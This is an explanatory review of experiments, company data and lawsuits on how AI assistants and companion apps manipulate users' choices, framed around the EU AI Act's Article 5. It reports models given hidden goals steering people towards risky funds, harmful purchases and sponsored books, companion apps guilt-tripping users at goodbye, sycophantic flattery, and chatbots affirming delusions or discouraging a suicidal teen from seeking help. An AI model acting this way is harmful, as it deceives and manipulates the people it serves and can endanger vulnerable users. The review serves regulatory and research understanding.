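Experiments can show how often talking to an assistant changes people's choices, though not what one particular buyer of a crypto token would otherwise have done. In the best-known studies, people chat with a model in a single session and then answer questions or make a choice. Some effects are close to zero and others exceed 30 percentage points. The measured outcomes range from a rating on a screen to the loss of a small bonus.

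### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's models, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. All nine followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements.
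2. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. Two groups chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. In both, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Under "non-explicit steering", they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group turned over cards that favoured one side.
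3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They could then act on it, first by signing a petition or asking to see a professional adviser, and then by giving up or risking part of a small bonus.

People who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. People who started on the other side counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint.

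The figures in brackets are the odds ratios Akbulut and colleagues report, relative to the cards. The percentages come from the participant counts in their appendix. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes 1, so the difference from the cards could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 46.8% | 55.1% (1.39) | 56.2% (1.46) |
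| Switched sides | 31.5% | 45.7% (1.83) | 49.1% (2.10) |
| Signed a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% (1.25) | 40.3% (1.34) |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% (1.25*) | 14.7% (1.25*) |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened preference | 16.8% | 41.7% (3.53) | 49.1% (4.76) |
| Switched funds | 35.2% | 62.3% (3.05) | 65.1% (3.44) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% (1.16*) | 19.7% (1.20*) |
| Invested the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% (1.38) | 62.3% (1.52) |
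| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened preference | 57.7% | 50.0% (0.73) | 58.7% (1.04*) |
| Switched supplements | 46.3% | 40.7% (0.79*) | 55.1% (1.42) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% (1.05*) | 21.4% (1.07*) |
| Paid for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% (1.02*) | 11.0% (1.16*) |

The largest effects were in finance, where explicit steering raised the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points. The share whose preferences strengthened roughly tripled, from 16.8% to 49.1%. The odds ratio for this change is higher, at 4.76, because it compares odds rather than shares.

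In health, the model without explicit steering did worse than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made its replies more scripted. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other two domains.

The effects on decisions about money were much smaller than those on opinions. Explicit steering raised the share who invested their bonus by 10 percentage points, the share who donated by less than 3 and the share who paid for a supplement by little more than 1. The investment result is hard to interpret because participants invested in their own final split between the funds, whichever fund it favoured, so someone who ignored the model's advice and invested counted the same as someone who followed it. Asking for an adviser is also an odd measure of manipulation, since a good adviser might talk the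 person out of a bad decision.

Participants in India often differed from those in the UK and the US. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Because the researchers pooled the three experimental groups for this comparison, it shows that people behaved differently in different countries, but not necessarily that the model's influence differed. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

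### What the instruction to manipulate added

The explicit instruction raised the share of policy responses with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but none of the four policy outcomes differed by more than 4 points between the two chat groups. Across all three domains, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant in only three of twelve comparisons.

Manipulative cues may still work. The share of people who switched sides on a policy differed by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 9, so the true effect could be large enough for a regulator to take seriously. The clearest difference was in health, where 55.1% switched supplements under explicit steering and 40.7% without it. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure cues in the health conversations because they had checked their automated scoring only on policy, so nobody knows whether the extra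 switches came with more cues.

Participants moved more towards the model's position when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information, but not when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a simple count of manipulative sentences is a poor measure of distortion, because it gives equal weight to a guilt trip that annoys people and a smear that persuades them.

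### What the cards can and cannot show

The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to a biased page, not what people would have decided without any attempt to influence them. After seeing the cards, 31.5% switched sides on a policy. Some of them might have done so anyway, but there was no group without cards to compare them with.

The experiment also does not compare manipulation with honest help, since the model had a hidden goal in both chat groups. Akbulut and colleagues created a version instructed only to help the user decide, but used it only in simulated conversations between two models, where 1.9% of its responses contained a manipulative cue. A fourth group of human participants talking to that version would have made the study far more useful under Article 5.

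The researchers randomly chose which option the model would promote, so the 30-point effect in finance includes people whom the model steered towards the *safe* fund. This is a sensible way to measure influence, but the figure is not an estimate of harm. The experiment ended with a debriefing, so it does not show whether the effects would have lasted.

### Steering people towards harmful choices

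Sabour and colleagues used a neutral assistant as their control and decided in advance which choices were harmful. They gave each of 233 participants three problems facing an imaginary person. About half considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Each problem had one option that suited the person's needs and budget. The other three were a product that might not exist, one that was too expensive, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.

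The remaining participants considered low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Here the good option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Everyone rated the four options, exchanged messages with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

The manipulative assistant was told it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. In the purchase problems, it led people to switch to a harmful option 33 percentage points more often than the neutral assistant did. In the emotional problems, the difference was 29.5 points (42.3% against 12.8%). Here too, adding a list of psychological tactics made little difference.

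The average ratings changed less. In the purchase problems, the rating of the option the manipulative assistant promoted rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10 with that assistant, and from 5.5 to 5.7 with the neutral one. Some of the switches may have been between options that people had rated almost equally, where a small change in ratings is enough to reverse the order.

The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each. Each person made three decisions, and the percentages count decisions rather than people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 120 separate people per group. The effects are still too large to be due to chance. Sabour and colleagues told participants the best answers at the end and did not follow up with them, so it is unknown whether the effects would have lasted.

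### Political persuasion

The largest experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

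Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise it to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

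These points are not percentage-point effects on choices. An average movement of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4, or that about a fifth of people moved by 47 and the rest did not move. In either case, we would not know how many people would vote differently.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how people vote. Before elections in the US, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). About a third of the effect across the experiments persisted for more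 than a month. Again, this was a change in stated preference, and nobody observed how the participants voted.

Both research teams found that the models persuaded people largely by citing facts, or what looked like facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that Lin and colleagues found a model was much less persuasive when it had to avoid factual claims.

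This makes it harder to apply the results to Article 5. If a voter changes her mind because a model shows her accurate information she had not seen, her ability to make an informed decision has probably improved. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 29.7% of the models' claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims do not seem to explain the extra persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. This makes it harder for a regulator to attribute the whole effect to deception. It is only weak evidence that false claims are harmless, though, because the increase was so small. The models also argued about familiar political issues, on which voters have other reasons for their opinions, whereas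 someone considering an obscure token may have little information about it except the returns an assistant has invented.

### Sponsored recommendations

In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A chatbot instructed to persuade raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that only listed those books first.

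The persuasive chatbot rarely fabricated claims, and did so only 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to the alternatives or described them perfunctorily. Only 22.3% of its users said they had noticed any bias. A regulator would need to argue that such selective description is manipulative or deceptive even when each sentence is accurate.

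After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar instead. In every group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues concluded that persuasion had produced genuine conviction, which seems too strong. Most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so the test is a poor measure of how much they wanted the book they had chosen.

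The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points among people who had used a search engine. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. This resembles the correction test suggested earlier for the token, but the result is less clear because people may have given up a book they liked out of annoyance at the experiment.

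The researchers picked the sponsored books in this study at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment is strong evidence that a sales instruction can change what people choose in a single session, but it was not designed to test whether people ended up worse off or whether the influence would last.

### How the experiments differ from real use

Most of these participants were doing paid online tasks, so they had a reason to finish the conversation but usually no personal problem to solve. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. Even so, the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a model outside a survey. The investor, by contrast, asked for advice about his own savings and stayed all evening. A paid volunteer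 might be less attentive than he was, or less eager to believe good news about the token.

What participants know about the experiment matters too. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more resistant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they saw it as politically biased. Akbulut and colleagues instead told participants in the finance and health experiments that they were testing a new platform, and revealed the real purpose afterwards. That is closer to ordinary use, although people may trust a research platform more than an unfamiliar trading app.

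The experiments also limited what people could check. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to search the web for information about the books. Outside an experiment, an investor can look up a token's past returns or ask his sister. If many people do this before spending a large sum, the experiments will overstate the effect on real decisions.

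In all of these studies, the researchers gave the models a goal. The results therefore show what an assistant can do when a company instructs it to promote something, which is a realistic situation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after mild encouragement in their instructions. It found that a short request from the user could almost eliminate such recommendations, so the effect on customers may depend on how they phrase their questions.

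The experiments are much weaker evidence against a company that didn't give its assistant such a goal. A regulator building a case against that company would need tests of how the assistant behaves with its normal instructions.

People covered by Article 5(1)(b) are largely missing from this research. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition, to protect them from distress. They found that participants with lower self-esteem made worse choices about purchases, but they tested more than twenty traits and circumstances, so one or two such links could easily appear by chance.

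### Why researchers cannot test for significant harm

Akbulut and colleagues discuss Article 5 directly and say they defined harmful outcomes to fall short of significant harm, because causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. American and British participants in the finance task could lose at most half of a one-dollar or one-pound bonus. Afterwards, everyone watched a video explaining the experiment and took a compulsory quiz to check they had understood it.

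These precautions are right, but they mean an ethical experiment will not directly prove the harm that a regulator may want to establish. Google DeepMind (2026) says it is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Even if it finds a way, the experiments would presumably have to stop well before anyone lost their savings or became ill.

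Researchers therefore use a *proxy*, an outcome they can measure in place of the one they care about. For example, doctors who want to prevent strokes may test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. They need evidence that lowering blood pressure with that kind of drug prevents strokes, not just that people with high blood pressure have more of them. Similarly, researchers would need evidence that a technique which changes people's imaginary portfolios also changes their real investments, even if people who choose risky imaginary portfolios also tend to take risks with their own money.

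### When a small outcome can stand in for a large one

A good proxy should at least involve a choice that is bad for the person making it. The donations in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments do not. The organisation always supported the participant's final view, so giving it 50 cents is not comparable to losing one's savings, even on a small scale. The imaginary portfolio is a better candidate, but a risky fund can be sensible for a young person with a secure job. Researchers could assign each participant a financial situation beforehand, as Sabour and colleagues did, and report separately on those the assistant steered towards the worse option.

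The effect may also depend on the stakes. In the policy experiments, explicit steering raised the share of people who switched sides by about 18 percentage points, the share who signed a petition by 7 and the share who donated by less than 3. These are different actions with different starting rates, so the pattern does not prove that higher stakes protect people. But it is a good reason not to apply the 18-point figure to a decision about €18,000.

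A direct test would keep the decision the same and vary only the amount of money. Researchers could give participants €1, €10 or €100 to invest after a conversation with or without false returns. If the false returns added 10, 9 and 9 points respectively, one could reasonably expect some effect on larger sums. If they added 10, 5 and 1, a regulator should not rely on the result from the €1 group. The researchers could refund any losses afterwards, as long as participants did not know this when they chose.

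Why participants follow the assistant also matters. With one dollar at stake, they may do so because it is the quickest way to finish the task, and they might check carefully before investing their own savings. Researchers could let participants search the web and could also ask them what they believed about the token. If participants could check and still invested because they believed the claimed returns, the result would be much more relevant to the man who lost his savings.

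Researchers could compare the experimental results with a company's customer records. If the techniques that change small investments in an experiment are also associated with larger purchases and heavier losses among real customers, the small investments become a more credible proxy. The records alone might be misleading, since an assistant may put more pressure on people who are already tempted to buy.

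In financial cases, the proxy only has to provide evidence about people's decisions, without reproducing the harm. If a regulator can show that false claims about returns are likely to make people put most of their savings into a speculative token, it can estimate the likely losses from the token's price history.

Psychological harm is harder to measure, because a small choice is weak evidence of how badly someone might eventually suffer. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a participant might come to prefer avoidance as an imaginary person's response to a quarrel with a friend. That shows that the assistant influenced a judgement about coping, but not that the participant would avoid their own friends or that doing so would make them seriously ill.

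## Evidence from longer use, company records and individual cases

Dependence on a chat assistant develops over weeks or months, so an experiment with a single conversation cannot detect it. Such an experiment also cannot detect gradual influence, such as when a user comes to trust the assistant's opinion above that of friends or a doctor. Each reply may look harmless. These effects also involve hundreds of small choices about whether to open the app, whom to confide in and whether to go out, rather than one purchase.

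Early reactions can be a poor guide to later ones, so an experiment that stops after one session can miss growing attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to warm versions that tried to build a relationship, and others to formal versions that avoided it. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Over the same period, people felt increasingly sad when the conversations ended, especially with the warm versions.

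### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known long trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

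In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people who used a voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they chatted. But the assigned condition affected how long people chatted, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 and 6.2 with the two voices. An analysis that compares people who chatted for equally long no longer compares the groups that randomisation made alike.

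The absence of an effect is only mildly reassuring, because participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average and the trial compared voices and topics rather than manipulative techniques.

People who chose to chat for longer did worse on all four outcomes. The trial cannot confirm Fortune's (2025) suggestion that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, because Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may both chat more and feel lonelier by the fourth. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start does not account for the break-up, which came later. The first measurements of dependence and problematic use also came after a week of chatting, so they may already have included part of any effect.

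Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, they would have had to randomly assign people to different amounts of daily use, such as five minutes or forty.

### Trials that remove the assistant or change its manner

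Later trials fill some of these gaps. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effect on loneliness was fairly small. If giving up AI had no effect on loneliness, there would be a 3% probability of a difference at least that large. The effect was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI.

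Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have expected to feel better. The result also provides little evidence about manipulation, because 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. If people stop asking colleagues about spreadsheets because an assistant answers their questions well, they may become a little lonelier, but the assistant isn't distorting their decisions in the sense of Article 5.

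*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, although a trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word games for comparison, the researchers might have mistaken an ordinary habit for something peculiar to AI companions.

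Kirk and colleagues came closest to the comparison that Article 5 calls for, because they kept the same model and changed one trait. They turned the model's warmth up or down with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that they added to or subtracted from the numbers it computes while writing. Users could not easily undo the change through conversation.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and their sense of being understood by 10 points. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions and weaker with the most effusive ones. Four weeks of conversations did not detectably improve psychological or social health.

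These are differences in average ratings, so we cannot tell from them how many people became dependent, and sadness at the end of a chat is far from significant harm. Part of the gap may come from the unusually cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already mildly warm, so the gap between an ordinary assistant and a very warm one would probably be smaller.

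Longer use may also affect where people turn for help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with much the same design as Fang and colleagues' experiment. Participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human in various situations. The paper reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. This measure is closer to a decision than a loneliness score is, although participants only stated a preference.

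These trials lasted between two and four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers about a year, but it is a survey of people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a popular companion app. It links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The 743 who did not reply may have lost interest, recovered or become too unwell to answer. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the missing participants.

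### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with emotional pressure

Some real companion apps pressure users to stay, much like the invented chatbot that pleaded with a woman who wanted to go to bed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded to an average of 37.4% of the goodbyes with guilt, hints of a secret or other emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

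These are percentages of goodbyes, and many people leave without saying one. In three collections of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell. The tactic would therefore reach a much smaller share of all conversations, though people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

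| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

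The paper's summary reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is this large because people who received the neutral reply sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people for an average of 82 seconds longer. Many people who stayed did so unwillingly. The researchers examined conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Some participants kept replying out of politeness.

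The promise of "one more thing" worked by making people curious, and it did not make them enjoy the conversation more. But the experiment did not compare it with an honest message that was equally interesting. The needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to abandon the app, but this one did not, so it might attract few complaints, like the mild dark pattern.

Nobody observed whether participants came back the next day, so the effect on use over weeks is unknown. In a further experiment, "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The tactic evidently does not need a long relationship, but 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion cannot show how it affects someone who has confided in the same one for a year.

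### What companies have counted in real conversations

Companies have records of what people do over months of ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

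Sharma and colleagues found a severe *potential* for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100. "Potential" means the conversation could have misled the user. In some of these conversations, Claude had emphatically confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The researchers separately counted signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, about 270, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

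Sharma and colleagues consider these last two figures likely underestimates, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the assistant. That is a good reason to think they missed some cases, but the figures could still overstate material distortion, because some of the people counted might have believed or done the same thing without Claude. Users often arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check what the person had believed beforehand.

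Classification errors also matter when the rates are this low. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale one level can separate "moderate" from "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The rate of disempowerment potential in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users or the kind of people who left ratings.

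OpenAI had already found that users' approval can be misleading. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that its automated evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users in an A/B test had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and still released the update. It later said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

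The withdrawal is good evidence that people may like an assistant that serves them badly. It does not show how many people made a different decision because of the flattery. OpenAI could have investigated this in the same A/B test by asking both groups what they believed about the risks of a plan they had discussed with ChatGPT and whether they had gone ahead with it.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress or attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

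| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are alarming, but any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis. In the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in 2023. The total for ChatGPT includes distressed users it may have made worse, others it may have helped, and many who would have been equally distressed without it. The attachment figure is harder to attribute to outside causes, because nobody becomes attached to ChatGPT without using it. But attachment alone does not mean that a decision was distorted.

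OpenAI would learn more from comparing versions than from a total. Suppose it gave an update to 10 million randomly chosen users and kept another 10 million on the old version. If 0.18% of the first group and 0.15% of the second showed signs of suicidal planning, the difference would be 3,000 people, far more than chance would explain. The company would still have to check whether the new version caused more distress or only made people more willing to talk about it.

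### What chat logs can establish about one person

Company totals cannot explain why a particular person acted as they did, but a log of that person's conversations can at least show what the assistant wrote and when, and whether the person's stated intentions changed afterwards. Lawsuits over the deaths of two American teenagers illustrate how much such evidence can establish.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed that October in a federal court in Florida, she alleged that the app had made him dependent and contributed to his death. According to her complaint, in their last exchange he asked a character what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character urged him to do so. The log records the words and when they were sent, but it cannot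 establish whether he understood "home" to mean death or had already decided to die.

The defendants argued, among other things, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. American courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not settle whether the app caused the death. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google. They did not disclose the terms, and no court ruled on causation in her case.

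The chat log is more central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork about seven months before his death. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The flags are evidence of what the company could have known. The number of mentions is a poor measure of influence, because a message urging someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide.

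In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the assistant had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. The earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but people already in danger may also be the most affected by a bad reply. The referrals matter too, though they do not cancel what the assistant wrote at other times. Whether he broke the terms of use is relevant to who was responsible, not to what influenced him.

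A log is often most informative when it shows a moment at which the person is still undecided. According to the Raines' complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If other evidence showed that he followed this advice, that would support a finding that the reply changed his decision about the sign. It would be weaker evidence that he would otherwise have survived, since nobody knows whether his family would have found the sign in time.

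California juries generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. Article 5(1)(a) raises much the same counterfactual problem. An EU authority would face a further difficulty, because failing to respond well to a person in crisis may not count as a manipulative or deceptive technique.

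The log of the man who bought the crypto token would be easier to interpret because his bank recorded when he transferred the money. If he rejected the token at 9.00, read the invented returns at 9.40 and paid at 9.50, the sequence would suggest that the false claim led him to buy. But a friend might have recommended the same token by text at 9.45, so a regulator would also want his other messages, his browsing history and the complete log, not just the passages each side chose to quote.

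Cases also reach court because something terrible happened. Other users may have had similar conversations without coming to harm, but their logs remain private. A case can therefore be good evidence about one person without showing how often similar harm occurs.

Regulators have often chosen claims that do not require them to prove why a particular user acted. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 over privacy and age checks. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, partly under consumer protection law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but did not accuse them of breaking the law.

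### How a provider could test for slow harm

The EU may soon require companies to look for emotional dependence before anyone is seriously harmed. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

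Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the main duties in Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they were very small companies, monitor them afterwards. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a child's earlier conversations unless safety required it.

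This duty concerns the likely effect of a design, so a regulator would not have to prove that a particular child had made a different decision or suffered significant harm. But a provider would have to decide what to measure, because the proposal does not ban emotional engagement and, as Roeingh points out, the boundary between attachment and dependency is unclear.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults' own accounts of their dependence do not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time. Time spent chatting is convenient to use because companies already record it, but a teenager who spends two hours revising chemistry with an assistant may be less dependent than one who spends twenty minutes and cannot sleep without saying goodnight to it. A provider would learn more by asking how children feel when the chatbot is unavailable and whether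 they still take their problems to other people.

A study of children would have to ask the children as well as their parents. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Their parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Among the children of that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. We can learn little about these children from the four-week trials, because Kirk and colleagues studied adults and the average age in Fang and colleagues' trial was 40.

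If researchers suspect that a chatbot feature makes children dependent, they could recruit children who already use it and remove it for half of them, chosen at random. This would be safer than giving the feature to children who don't yet have it, which would be wrong. For example, if a chatbot tells children it missed them, the trial could turn off those messages for one group and leave them on for the other. The provider could test adults first and agree in advance on signs of distress that would stop the trial.

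The effect of memory needs testing in the same way. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied whether the model could use a person's earlier chats, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. This is only weak evidence about dependence in children, but it is a reason not to assume that removing memory would solve the problem.

The trial should also include a period without the chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a questionnaire in the third week would have missed most of this. A provider could ask both groups to stop for two weeks, then compare how distressed they were, how many returned early and whether they spent more time with other people. If children who had used the warmer version found it much harder to stop, that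 would be better evidence of dependence than a high satisfaction score.

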